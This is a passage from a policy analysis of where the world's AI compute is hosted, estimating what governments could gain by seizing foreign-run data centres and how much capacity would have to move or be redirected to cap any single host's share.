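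Washington is thus claiming authority over companies that are neither American nor on American territory, on the ground that their chips are subject to American export law. The claim may not hold. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not subject to export rules, and it supported a bill that would have expanded its powers over remote access. The rule also exempts computing for commercial recommendation systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees, so ByteDance might be able to keep some of its Malaysian capacity. Nor does the rule cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese firm could still rent chips in Virginia, where the United States would be the host country.

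### The planned campus in Abu Dhabi

In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia (Brookings, *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, 2026). The Emirati plans included a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati technology company G42 would build the first gigawatt, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. The partners expected the first 200 megawatts to open in 2026.

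The roles are divided differently than in Johor. The builder comes from the host country, while the operators and the best-known customer are American. A smaller project in Abu Dhabi already has a similar structure. According to CNAS, Oracle runs a cloud there for an Emirati government department, with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips and infrastructure from G42.

The United States controls the supply of chips. Since the November rule, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to the Emirates unless every party to the transaction is pre-approved, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Because the rule applies to each new shipment, Washington could stop the campus from growing at almost any stage.

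At Nusajaya's ratio of about 1,200 H100e per megawatt of computing power, the campus's first 200 megawatts would hold about 250,000 H100e. The first gigawatt would hold about 1.2 million, or 3% of the 39 million that the world is likely to have in January 2027. All 5 gigawatts would hold 16% of that total, but the full campus will take years to build, and the world's stock will be much larger by then.

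To seize the first gigawatt, the Emirati government would mainly need to remove the American operators and take over the computers, because an Emirati company would have built the site. The government would gain about 1.2 million H100e, far more than it gets from the government cloud. The United States would lose the use of the same amount, equal to about 4% of the compute it would host at home. The loss would affect OpenAI much more than the country as a whole.

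The Emirati gain would also shrink quickly. The United States would almost certainly stop supplying new chips, while the world's stock has been growing about 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, a seized fleet with 3% of the world's compute would have little more than 1% a year later. The same is true for any host that depends on a rival for new chips, so seizing a fleet is most useful to such a host for a short period or as a bargaining tool.

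China would lose nothing, since the campus is meant for American and Emirati customers. It could gain a lot if the Emirates then rented the chips to China, because 1.2 million H100e would replace all the computing capacity China now uses remotely. That would be worse for the United States than losing the compute alone. But the Emirati government would have strong reasons not to rent the chips to China if it still wanted American chips or military protection.

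A host can also exert pressure without seizing anything. Brookings notes that host states could gain leverage over the United States in a diplomatic dispute if large parts of the US AI industry depended on sites that would be expensive to move. Physical attack is a separate risk, and in March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East.

### Rented data centres in Southeast Asia

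Host governments in Southeast Asia could take compute away from China. ChinaTalk calculates that three campuses in Johor, Malaysia, have about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites with likely Chinese tenants. The Malaysian government could therefore seize nearly all of this compute by itself. Most of the rest is at an Oracle site on the Indonesian island of Batam.

If Malaysia took the whole million H100e, it would have about 3% of the world's compute as of October 2026. By the Institute for Progress's estimate, China's usable compute would fall from 4.6 million H100e to 3.6 million, a loss of more than a fifth. The loss for advanced training would be closer to a third. Some companies would suffer much more than others. Losing all overseas compute could stretch the time between major releases by the Chinese developer Moonshot from about six months to more than a year,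 according to a person familiar with the company cited in Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance could offset some of the loss with chips they are believed to have stockpiled, according to the Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

Malaysia probably could not use so much compute for its own AI development, at least at first. Its best option might be to sell access, and both powers would have reasons to bid. Selling access would also risk its supply of new chips, since the November rule requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Malaysia. The US Commerce Department has said that it may respond with import restrictions if countries tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Malaysia is still working out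 what it hosts, and in November its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

The United States would lose little compute of its own, because Chinese firms are the main customers. Some American investors would lose property, since the investment firm Bain Capital backs the company that runs one of the three Johor campuses. The US government would also lose influence over who uses the chips, because a government that had seized them would be very unlikely to apply to BIS for a licence.

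Whether the seizure helped or hurt the United States would depend on what Malaysia did next. If it disconnected the Chinese firms, the American lead over China would widen. If it threw out the owners but kept the Chinese customers, China would keep its million H100e, and the November rule would no longer limit how it used them. The Chinese government might encourage Malaysia to do this if it expected to lose the chips under American rules.

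### Which share a siting rule should count

A siting rule should count compute by host country, because only the host can take physical control of the chips. If an American company moved half its chips abroad, a count by owner would not change, but the US government could seize only half as much of the company's compute.

A count by user would be even less stable, because customers can change within weeks, whereas moving a data centre takes years. Oracle, for instance, cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, after US officials raised concerns. A user count would also overstate China's strength in a crisis, because it would include about a million H100e that the US or Malaysian government could cut off.

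Counting compute only by host country can still mislead, especially about the United States. The US hosts 72% of the world's compute and all other countries host 28%, a ratio of about 2.6 to 1. But if the US government seized the data centres at home, it could also order American companies to shut off their sites abroad. Those sites hold about 10% of the world's compute, if the review of foreign projects is a fair guide. Other countries would then have 18%, and the ratio would rise to 4 to 1.

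Their governments could respond by seizing the American sites on their territory, recovering whatever compute they could operate without the companies. The true ratio would probably be between 2.6 and 4, depending on how fast they acted and how well the chips ran without their owners. Counting capacity by host country can also overstate the power of a country such as Malaysia, which could seize a large number of chips but would struggle to replace them as they aged.

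The simplest correction is to keep the host count for the country that might carry out a seizure, but to count compute in other countries in full only if they could keep it running after the seizing country's companies withdrew. By that standard, a new data centre in Europe or Asia does less to balance the United States if an American company runs it than if a local one does.

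## How large a share would make a seizure decisive

The United States hosts 72% of the world's AI compute. Whether seizing that compute would be decisive depends on the test used. A seizure could plausibly count as decisive if it gave the host more compute than everyone else combined, more than its strongest single rival by some chosen ratio, or enough to run a frontier programme, meaning one that can build models about as capable as the world's best. Under these tests, the limit on a single host's share could be anywhere from a twentieth of the world's compute to well over half.

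### Comparing the host with its rivals

If a host has a share s of the world's compute, everyone else together has 1 − s, and the host's advantage over them is

ratio = s ÷ (1 − s)

The ratio is 1 at a share of 50%, 2 at two thirds and 9 at 90%. It rises faster as the share grows, from 1 to 1.5 between 50% and 60% and from 4 to 9 between 80% and 90%. The American share of 72% gives a ratio of about 2.6.

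The first test, more compute than everyone else combined, sets the limit at one half. It assumes that the other countries respond to a seizure together. After an American seizure, they would have to quickly pool chips, engineers and models with China. Some of them currently do the opposite. The Dutch government, for example, blocks sales of the most advanced chip-making machines to China, according to *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast episode from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. A ratio of 2.6 is therefore close to the smallest advantage the United States could expect.

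If the rest of the world splits into k blocs of equal size, each has (1 − s) ÷ k, and the host's advantage over any one of them is k times as large:

| Host's share | Ratio to a united rest | Ratio to each of two equal blocs | Ratio to each of four equal blocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| One third | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| One half | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 72% | 2.6 | 5.1 | 10.3 |

Actual blocs would not be equal. If all the countries other than the United States and China stayed together, their 18% of compute would make them the strongest rival, and the American advantage would be 4 to 1. If each acted alone, China would be the strongest rival, with about 10%, and the American advantage would be 7 to 1. If they all sided with the United States, their combined bloc would have nine times China's compute.

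The second test, a lead over the strongest single rival, does not assume that rivals would unite, but it requires choosing a maximum ratio. A maximum of 1 would be very strict, because the largest host would fail unless another host had exactly as much compute. Setting it any higher requires estimating how much AI capability the extra compute provides.

### Enough compute for a frontier programme

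The third test is how much compute a developer needs to compete at all, whatever its rivals have. OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e, based on the company's disclosure that its rented data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts and on the specifications of the chips it probably had. Epoch AI got a similar result from reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year. The world total is less certain because nobody knows how long new chips take to come into use. About 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

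Other developers have less computing capacity. In September 2026 Epoch AI published median estimates for December 2025 of 1.6 million H100e for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's frontier lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges are wide, and DeepMind's figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million. By this estimate, SpaceXAI had 4% to 5% of the world's working compute. Yet its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, scored slightly higher than OpenAI's o3, released in April, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests.

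A government that stopped serving customers could manage with an even smaller share. Research and training used only about half of OpenAI's compute, or 5% to 7% of the world's total.

By this test, the United States and China already have enough compute, and Malaysia, with about 3%, is close. But having enough compute to compete does not by itself give a host a lead, so the test is a poor measure of whether a seizure would be decisive. China hosts about as much compute as OpenAI has, yet its models still trail American ones, partly because many companies share the chips.

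The test would also be almost impossible to meet. Keeping every host below 10% would take more than ten hosts of similar size, and a 5% limit would take more than twenty. Only 24 countries have cloud chips suited to training advanced models, according to the Oxford count.

The amount needed is rising as well. Epoch AI gives the example of two leading developers that start with 20% of the world's compute between them, and whose compute grows a third faster than the total. Together they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. If they split their share evenly, each would pass a third of the world's compute in about four years. Epoch AI calls the illustration naïve, but a limit based on what a frontier developer uses today would soon be out of date.

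### Converting a ratio into months

The most useful estimate of how far a compute advantage puts a country ahead in AI comes from the Institute for Progress, whose estimates of Chinese compute appear in the previous sections. The top American labs have access to about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even including what the Chinese labs rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that the institute's researchers used the past relationship between compute and AI capability to conclude that this advantage alone should put American models about 13 months ahead. A less reliable account, Live Trading News' *United States vs China* (2026), reports that they measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index.

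The lag would be an estimated 13 months if the Chinese labs learned nothing from American models. The observed lag is roughly 6.5 months, and the researchers attribute the difference to copying.

If each doubling of compute adds the same number of months, the lead grows with the logarithm of the ratio. Sixteen is four doublings, so each one is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months:

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(ratio)

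According to ChinaTalk, each step up in capability requires multiplying the amount of compute, which is a reason to expect this shape. 80,000 Hours also compares the effect of copying, which closes about half the gap, to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. That is two doublings, or 6.5 months by the formula. The formula therefore reproduces the institute's figures, but they all come from one analysis, so they do not confirm it independently.

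| Comparison | Ratio | Lead before copying |
|---|---|---|
| United States and a united rest of the world (72:28) | 2.6 | 4.4 months |
| The same, if American companies also shut off their sites abroad (72:18) | 4 | 6.5 months |
| United States and China (72:10) | 7.2 | 9.3 months |
| Host with one half, rivals with a quarter each | 2 | 3.25 months |
| Host with one half and a united rest | 1 | None |
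| Host with one third and a united rest | 0.5 | Host is 3.25 months behind |

If China has 15% of the world's compute instead of 10%, the American lead over it falls from 9.3 months to 7.4. The change is modest for such a large correction because the lead depends on the logarithm of the shares, so errors in the shares have less effect on it.

Applying the formula to countries is a bigger leap, because it assumes that each government would pool the chips on its soil into one programme and divide them between training and other uses in a similar way. The ratio of 16 compares the compute that labs can use, while the 72:10 ratio compares the compute located in each country. The ratio of 16 cannot apply to countries, because the Institute for Progress expects China to have access to 4.6 million H100e by the end of 2026, and 16 times that is about 74 million, more than the whole world is likely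 to have by then. ServerNews describes the 16-fold advantage as one in compute for training.

The value of 3.25 months per doubling is also uncertain. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, so a developer with a sixteenth as much would need two years to reach OpenAI's present level, but the institute's lag is only 13 months. The difference may arise because better software makes each chip more productive and these improvements spread to everyone. To explain the whole difference, software would have to make compute about 3.2 times as effective each year. If a host could keep such improvements secret, the lag would be closer to two years, or six months per doubling. The United States would then lead a united rest of the world by about 8 months and China by about 17.

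The relation could also change over time. Qian's essay *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis on how OpenAI and Anthropic use their combined compute. Pre-training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, took 67% in early 2024 and was set to fall to 7% by late 2026. Post-training, which then teaches the model particular skills, was set to rise from about 5% to 55%. A relation fitted mostly to models from the pre-training era may be a poor guide to how much an extra doubling helps now.

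The formula estimates the size of a lead, not how long a host would take to gain it. American and Chinese labs have had unequal compute for years, and 13 months is the lead that this should produce. A host that seized chips today would first have to get them working under new management, then plan and carry out training runs. Its lead would grow from whatever it was before the seizure.

The size of a lead also doesn't show how long a rival needs to catch up. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, treats the gap as the time one country takes to match another's capabilities. But a rival whose models are six months behind today might need a year to match the leader's current model if it has just lost many of its chips.

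If China lost the million H100e it rents abroad, for instance, the formula would give a setback of only one to two months. This is a national average, and a developer such as Moonshot, which relies heavily on rented chips, could face a much longer delay.

The formula also implies that, at the recent growth rate, a host cut off from new chips would lose about 4.5 months of lead a year, so an American lead of 4.4 months over a united rest of the world would disappear in about twelve months. The United States may well be able to prevent this, since the most advanced chips come from TSMC, which depends on equipment from America and its allies, as AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out.

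### How far copying shrinks a lead

Developers usually copy a stronger model through distillation. They ask it millions of questions, record the answers and any reasoning they can see, and train their own model to imitate them. Anthropic says its Claude models exchanged more than 151 million messages with the Chinese company Alibaba in three months.

The Institute for Progress's estimate that distillation recovers half the lead relies on little evidence, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek's distillation experiments with its R1 model. ChinaTalk suspects that the total benefit of following a leader is larger, because distillation is only one part of it. A developer a few months behind can also buy specialised training data for much less than the leader paid, and can learn about techniques the leader has already tested.

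Others expect less from distillation. Chan argued in written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026 that it improves models only to a limited extent. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in the newsletter Interconnects, describes its benefits as "very jagged", with massive gains in some skills, especially where a developer has no full training process of its own.

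Copying may also help a rival approach the leader without helping it get ahead. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese outlet's paraphrase, he thought distillation would at best keep closing the gap, and that it would be difficult to surpass the leader that way.

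After a seizure, copying would probably recover less than half the lead. Distillation works because American companies sell access to their best models, and a government that had taken over their data centres could end that access abroad. ChinaTalk reasons that even if American developers only held back new models for six more months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from.

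Companies already restrict what customers can see. Anthropic reports early evidence that distillers harvest 90% to 99% less data because of its defences, although it expects attackers to find ways around them. Hiding a model's reasoning helps less with coding, because customers can still see the model's actions, such as editing files and running tests.

A rival could still steal the model or copy research ideas. But as ChinaTalk notes, even deploying distilled or stolen models at scale requires compute, so a rival that copied everything would still run far fewer copies than the host. The 72:28 ratio would still apply in full to military or economic uses that depend on the number of copies.

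### Whether a lead grows by itself

Under the formula, a lead stays constant as long as the compute ratio does. That might stop being true once AI systems do much of AI research. Most of this work is writing software, so a model that codes by itself can help build its successor. A host with more chips could run more copies of a better model and so find improvements faster than its rivals.

If a seizure let the host progress one and a half times as fast as everyone else, it would gain six months a year. A lead of 4.4 months would grow to more than 10 months after one year and more than 16 after two. So the host would only need to keep its advantage for a limited time, and even a small initial lead might be decisive.

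Anthropic has made a version of this argument, suggesting in a paper on two possible futures for 2028 that a lead of 12 to 24 months could become locked in as AI speeds up the training of new models. The company would benefit from the limits it recommends on Chinese access to chips and models, which is a reason for caution. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also expects compute to settle the outcome. In its scenario, China stays three to six months behind the United States through 2028 and never fully closes the gap, even though it steals finished models. But the group thinks a rapid acceleration of AI research in the 2030s would favour China.

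The opposing argument is that rivals would speed up too. A country six months behind has research tools about as good as the leader had six months earlier, so its own work speeds up after a delay. CNAS (2026) reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax already claims its M2.7 model was the first to assist in its own training. CNAS also warns that AI-assisted research could soon speed up development and make each round of distillation more valuable to China.

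Ideas also spread between labs. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several labs followed OpenAI's first reasoning model within months, sometimes using several times less training compute. Epoch AI, which gives both examples, still thinks such spillovers are probably too small to close the gap between labs with little compute and those with a lot.

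Chinese models showed little sign of falling further behind American ones in 2026, up to the autumn, even though the United States was receiving a rising share of new chips. This suggests that leads were not yet growing by themselves. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average from 2023 to late 2025 (range 4 to 14), and 80,000 Hours gives about six and a half months for late 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Epoch AI put the gap between two recent models, Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at six to seven months.

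Later evidence suggests a wider gap, but it has other explanations. Tom's Hardware reported in November that the gap could grow to nine months because of tighter rules on renting chips and better defences against distillation. The leading Chinese model scored 47 on one widely used index and the leading American model 65, but a recent change to the index's method had slightly lowered Chinese scores.

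The steady gap is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months. An estimate in ChinaTalk adds about two months to the observed lead to account for this. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has also risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI, so a seven-month lag now covers nearly twice as much capability. This speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and it started too early to be good evidence that AI is doing the research.

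The record up to late 2026 fits a constant lead better than a growing one, but it doesn't rule out that leads had started to grow, because copying would have hidden some of the effect. A government planning for a seizure would have to take this possibility seriously, since the host could cut off much of the copying at the same time.

### Why one half and one third

Nobody has established how long a lead must be to be decisive. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be to slow down safely, and none seemed to have a clear answer. From the policies they favoured, she concluded that their implicit answer was "the larger, the better". The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* also recommends extending the American lead.

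The numbers that people do mention vary widely. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, described the American lead as "only six to nine months" and said that every month counted. The AI Futures Project's scenario has a lead of three to six months that China never overcomes, and Anthropic writes of 12 to 24 months. Each of these implies a very different share of compute. Solving the formula for s gives the share that a host would need for a given lead over a united rest of the world:

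| Lead | Ratio needed | Host's share of world compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.9 | About 65% |
| 6 months | 3.6 | About 78% |
| 12 months | 13 | About 93% |
| 24 months | 170 | More than 99% |

The United States is already over the limit if a three-month lead is decisive, but still under it if a six-month lead is needed and all other countries unite. The last two rows extrapolate well beyond the data, since no country has ever had a 13-fold advantage over a united rest of the world, let alone a 170-fold one.

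Shares of one half and one third avoid the need to choose a number of months, because a host at those shares has no lead in compute. At one half, a united rest of the world has as much compute as the host. At one third, the rest of the world can split into two equal blocs that each match the host. For k equal blocs, the share is 1 ÷ (k + 1). Two blocs are a reasonable case to plan for, because the United States and China would probably remain rivals even after a third country seized the compute on its soil.

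These limits are illustrative and could be too strict or too loose. If a lead of a few months turned out to be harmless, a host could safely have more than half. If many rivals split the rest of the world's compute, one third would not be low enough. A host with a third whose strongest rival had only a tenth would have 3.3 times that rival's compute and a lead of more than five months. Neither limit meets the third test, because even a third of the compute working at the end of 2025 was 4 to 5 million H100e, at least twice what OpenAI was using.

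Both limits also treat each host as a separate actor. Three hosts with a third of the compute each would satisfy the stricter limit, but two of them acting together would have twice the compute of the other host and a 3.25-month lead.

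## How much capacity would have to move or be built

The United States has 72% of the world's AI compute, far above both limits suggested so far, one half and one third. A host with half has no more compute than everyone else combined, and a host with one third has no more than either of two equal rival blocs. Governments and companies could reduce the American share by moving installed chips abroad, by building abroad while American capacity stays constant, or by sending more of each year's new chips elsewhere. The formulas below give how much compute each method requires, where s is the host's present share of the world's stock and t is the target share.

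### Moving installed chips

A chip that moves from one country to another leaves the world total unchanged, so the host simply has to give up the difference between its present share and its target:

share of the world's stock to move = s − t

For the United States, that is 22% of the world's stock to reach one half and 39% to reach one third.

The chips can go to any country that would stay under the limit after receiving them. A limit of one half hardly restricts where they go, because China would have only 32% of the world's stock even if it received all of them. With a limit of one third, China could receive chips equal to at most 23% of the world's stock, and other countries would have to take at least the remaining 15%.

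### Building elsewhere while the host stands still

Suppose instead that nobody touches the chips in the United States, but all new capacity goes to other countries. The American amount stays at s while the world total grows, and the American share reaches t when the total is s ÷ t times its present size. The amount to build is therefore

new capacity, as a share of the present stock = s ÷ t − 1

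This comes to 44% of the present stock of AI chips for a share of one half, and 116% for a share of one third.

Building takes 1 ÷ t times as much compute as moving, which is twice as much for a limit of one half and three times as much for one third. This is because moving a chip out of the host lowers the host's total and raises everyone else's, while building a new one elsewhere only raises everyone else's.

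| | Limit of one half | Limit of one third |
|---|---|---|
| Moving, share of world stock | 22% | 39% |
| Moving, at 15 million H100e (January 2026) | 3.3 million | 5.8 million |
| Moving, at 39 million H100e (January 2027, projected) | 8.6 million | 15.1 million |
| Building, share of world stock | 44% | 116% |
| Building, at 15 million H100e | 6.6 million | 17.4 million |
| Building, at 39 million H100e | 17.2 million | 45.2 million |

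Even the smallest figure in the table is equal to about three sites the size of Colossus 2.

The percentages are more reliable than the numbers of chips, because estimates of the world total differ. King's count of about 20 million H100e is a third higher than the January 2026 total used here. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that more than 60 large sites had 12 million H100e in July 2026, about 27% of the world's deployed compute. That implies a world total of 44 million, which is probably too high because some of those sites were still under construction.

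The January 2027 figures are slightly low for another reason. If the United States kept receiving 78% of new compute in the second half of 2026, its share would be about 74% by January 2027, and the amount to move would rise by almost a million H100e under either limit.

All these sums assume that every chip outside the United States would keep working for the other countries after an American seizure. If Washington ordered American companies to shut off their sites abroad, the others would have only 18%. Suppose companies move a share m of the world's stock abroad, and the new hosts could keep a fraction q of it running without American help. The two sides are then equal when

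0.72 − m = 0.18 + qm, which gives m = 0.54 ÷ (1 + q)

If local staff could run everything that moved, 27% of the world's stock would have to move, instead of 22%. If they could run half of it, 36% would have to move. The same correction has a larger effect on building. The new capacity would have to equal 0.54 ÷ q of the stock, where q is the share of new sites that would survive an American withdrawal. That is 54% of the stock if all of them would survive and 108% if half would. If none would, no amount of building would be enough.

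### Redirecting new chips

The stock is growing so quickly that a change in where new chips go can do the same work as moving old ones. Call the world's stock today 1 and suppose that it grows to g over some period. The flow of new compute is then g − 1. If the host receives a share x of that flow, it ends up with s + x(g − 1), and this has to equal its target share of the larger total, tg. Solving for x gives

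host's permitted share of new chips = (tg − s) ÷ (g − 1)

The baseline growth factor is 2.6 a year. According to the Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, that is the ratio of all AI chips sold by the second quarter of 2026 to all those sold by a year earlier, measured in peak eight-bit operations. With g = 2.6, the United States could take (1.3 − 0.72) ÷ 1.6, or about 36%, of one year's new chips and finish the year with half the world's compute. To finish with a third, it could take only 9%.

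Spreading the change over two years makes it gentler. The stock would grow 6.8-fold, and the permitted shares would rise to 46% and 27%.

Growth may well slow down, which would tighten these limits. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts growth at about 2.2-fold a year today, down from 3.4-fold historically, and projects a fall to 1.25-fold by 2031. It attributes the slowdown mainly to a shortage of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Epoch AI finds that growth in the compute added each quarter slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch also finds signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

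| Period | Growth of the stock (g) | US share of new chips, to reach one half | US share of new chips, to reach one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year at the present pace | 2.6 | 36% | 9% |
| Two years at the present pace | 6.8 | 46% | 27% |
| One year at the average pace since 2022 | 3.3 | 40% | 17% |
| One year at Europe 2031's present pace | 2.2 | 32% | 1% |
| One year at Europe 2031's pace for 2031 | 1.25 | Not possible | Not possible |
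| Early 2026 to 2031, Europe 2031's forecast | About 12 | 48% | 30% |

The last row uses the growth given in *Europe 2031*, from about 30 gigawatts of capacity at the start of 2026 to around 370 in 2031. These figures are in electric power rather than H100e, so they probably understate the growth in compute.

"Not possible" means that the host would still be over the limit at the end of the year even if it received no new chips. Redirecting new chips can bring the host down to the limit within a period only if g is at least s ÷ t, which is 1.44 for a limit of one half and 2.16 for one third. At the present pace, the stock grows by those factors in about five and ten months. If growth fell to 1.25-fold a year and the United States received no new chips, its share would take more than a year and a half to fall to one half and almost three and a half years to fall to one third.

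To lower the United States' share of the world's stock of AI chips to one half in a single year, its share of new chips would have to fall from 78%, the level in the first half of 2026, to 36%. The share going to all other countries would have to rise from 22% to 64%. To lower the US share of the stock to one third, other countries would have to receive 91% of new chips. If China's share of new chips stayed near 10%, countries other than the United States and China would have to receive about 81%. They would end the year with 57% of the stock, so at least two of them would need to be large hosts.

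If the year began in January 2027 with 39 million H100e worldwide, the world would add about 62 million. The United States would receive almost 49 million of these at its recent rate, but only 23 million under a plan to bring its share of world capacity to one half, so 26 million H100e would be redirected to other countries. That is three times the 8.6 million that would have to move if companies instead relocated installed chips at the start of the year. Redirection involves more chips because it must offset the imbalance that would otherwise be added during the year as well as correct the existing one.

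The methods can be combined. If companies also move a share m of the world's original stock out of the host, the permitted share of new chips rises to (tg − s + m) ÷ (g − 1). At the present pace, each tenth of the world's stock that moves lets the United States receive another 6 percentage points of the year's new chips. To reach one third within a year, the United States could receive 15% of new chips if 10% of the world's stock moved out, compared with 9% if none moved.

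### Counting blocs instead of hosts

All the calculations so far treat the United States as acting alone, so moving a chip from Texas to Norway counts as progress toward balance. Chinese planners would probably see it differently. If they expected Norway to side with the United States in a crisis, the move would not reduce the computing capacity they might face.

In the extreme case, every country except China sides with the United States, even after a seizure, and the world's compute is split 90:10. By the previous section's rule of thumb, each doubling of the ratio adds 3.25 months to the lead, so the American side would be about ten months ahead before accounting for copying. The same formulas apply to a bloc, but every chip moved or built would have to go to China, the only country outside the bloc.

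| Limit on the US-led bloc | Moving to China | Building in China | China's share of one year's new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity (50:50) | 40% of world stock, or 6 million H100e | 80%, or 12 million | 75% |
| Two to one (67:33) | 23%, or 3.5 million | 35%, or 5.3 million | 48% |

The amounts in H100e are based on the January 2026 total. Moving enough compute to reach parity would give China five times what it has now, while building enough would give it nine times as much. By the same rule of thumb, a two-to-one limit would leave the US-led bloc a little over three months ahead. That limit would require about half as much moving, or less than half as much building, as parity.

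American export controls have the opposite aim. In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) treat democracies as one group that has "a narrow window to pull ahead". Spreading American data centres among those democracies would fit their proposal. It could bring the share of capacity hosted in the United States below half, while the US-led bloc kept its 90%.

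### Dividing the other 18%

Some, but not all, other countries would probably side with the United States. No source divides the 18% of compute outside the United States and China by alliance, but a rough split is possible.

Europe 2031 assumes that Europe has about 5% of the world's AI compute. Estimates of AI electricity use in 2024 suggest that South Korea has about 4%. If Japan, Canada and Australia together have another 2%, American allies have about 11%. Malaysia has around 3%, mostly in the Johor campuses that serve Chinese customers, and another 3% is a reasonable guess for Singapore, Indonesia, India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia together. That leaves about 1% for countries close to China, such as Russia and Pakistan. This group is based on political ties, because China's only formal mutual-defence treaty is with North Korea, and 1% may be too high.

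The boundaries are uncertain too. Thailand is a formal ally of the United States, but under the American rule of November 2026 exporters need a licence to send advanced chips there, as they do for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil. The Gulf states buy American chips and weapons but also trade heavily with China, and their position in a crisis is hard to predict.

| Who sides with whom | US side | Chinese side | Uncommitted | Moving to bring the US side to one half | Building to bring the US side to one half |
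|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every other country joins the US | 90% | 10% | 0% | 40% | 80% |
| Allies join the US, neutral states stay out | 83% | 11% | 6% | 33% | 66% |
| Allies join the US, neutral states join China | 83% | 17% | 0% | 33% | 66% |
| Allies stay out as well | 72% | 11% | 17% | 22% | 44% |

The second and third rows require moving the same amount of capacity because the limit applies only to the American side, but the results would be quite different. If neutral states joined neither side and received all the relocated chips, the United States and its allies would have 50% of the world's compute, the neutral states 39% and the Chinese side 11%. China could then match the American side only if every neutral state joined China's side. Making the two sides equal without the neutral states would require moving 36% of the world's compute to China and its partners.

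Dividing capacity equally among three blocs would require moving even more of it. The United States and its allies would have to give up 50% of the world's stock to get down to one third, with 22% going to China's side and 27% to the neutral states.

Present plans would not change this distribution much. Europe 2031 projects that the American share will be slightly under 70% in 2031. It also describes a more ambitious European policy that would raise Europe's share to 15% and cut the American share by about nine points, to about 60%. The US-led bloc would still have about as much compute as before.

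Outside Europe, the forecast lists almost 24 gigawatts of announced large projects. About 16 of these would be in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India and Brazil, and the rest in South Korea and Canada. If these projects and Europe's planned 21 gigawatts were all built, the neutral states would have about a third of the new capacity, close to their share in the rough split above. But many announced projects are never finished, and Europe 2031 expects the largest ones outside the United States and Europe to be the riskiest.

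### If an ally seizes or defects

An ally could seize the American-owned data centres on its territory without joining China. If an ally with 4% of the world's compute did so and the neutral states stayed out, the American side would fall from 83% to 79% and the Chinese side would stay at 11%. By the rule of thumb, the American lead would shrink from 9.5 months to 9.2. The ally's 4% would be far too little to give it a lead over anyone.

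Defection would have a larger effect, because the same chips would leave one side and join the other. The split would be 79:15, and the lead would fall to just under eight months. If all the allies defected, the lead would fall to 5.6 months. So no single ally can currently change the balance between the United States and China much, and the American share alone is enough to keep a substantial lead.

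This would change if the United States moved its chips to allies to meet a limit on each host's share. If it moved 22% of the world's stock to one ally that already had 4%, no host would have more than half, but the ally would have 26%. If that ally then defected to China, the American side would have 57% and the Chinese side 37%, a ratio of about 1.5. The American lead would fall from 9.5 months to about two.

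Spreading the same chips over ten allies would give each only about two extra points, so one defection would matter much less. That would suit Washington but make the relocation less valuable to China. If China regarded the allies as loyal, its only gain from the move would be the chance that one of them might change sides.

### If China has 5% or 15%

The baseline puts China's share at 10%. A 5% share would fit Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. *Europe 2031* also puts China's share at about 5% when measured in H100 equivalents, but at 11.5% when measured in gigawatts.

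At the other end, MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the Japanese bank, gives China 15%, the European Union less than 5% and all other countries 5%. It credits Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, so it repeats older estimates and adds no independent evidence. The most likely range is still 10% to 15%.

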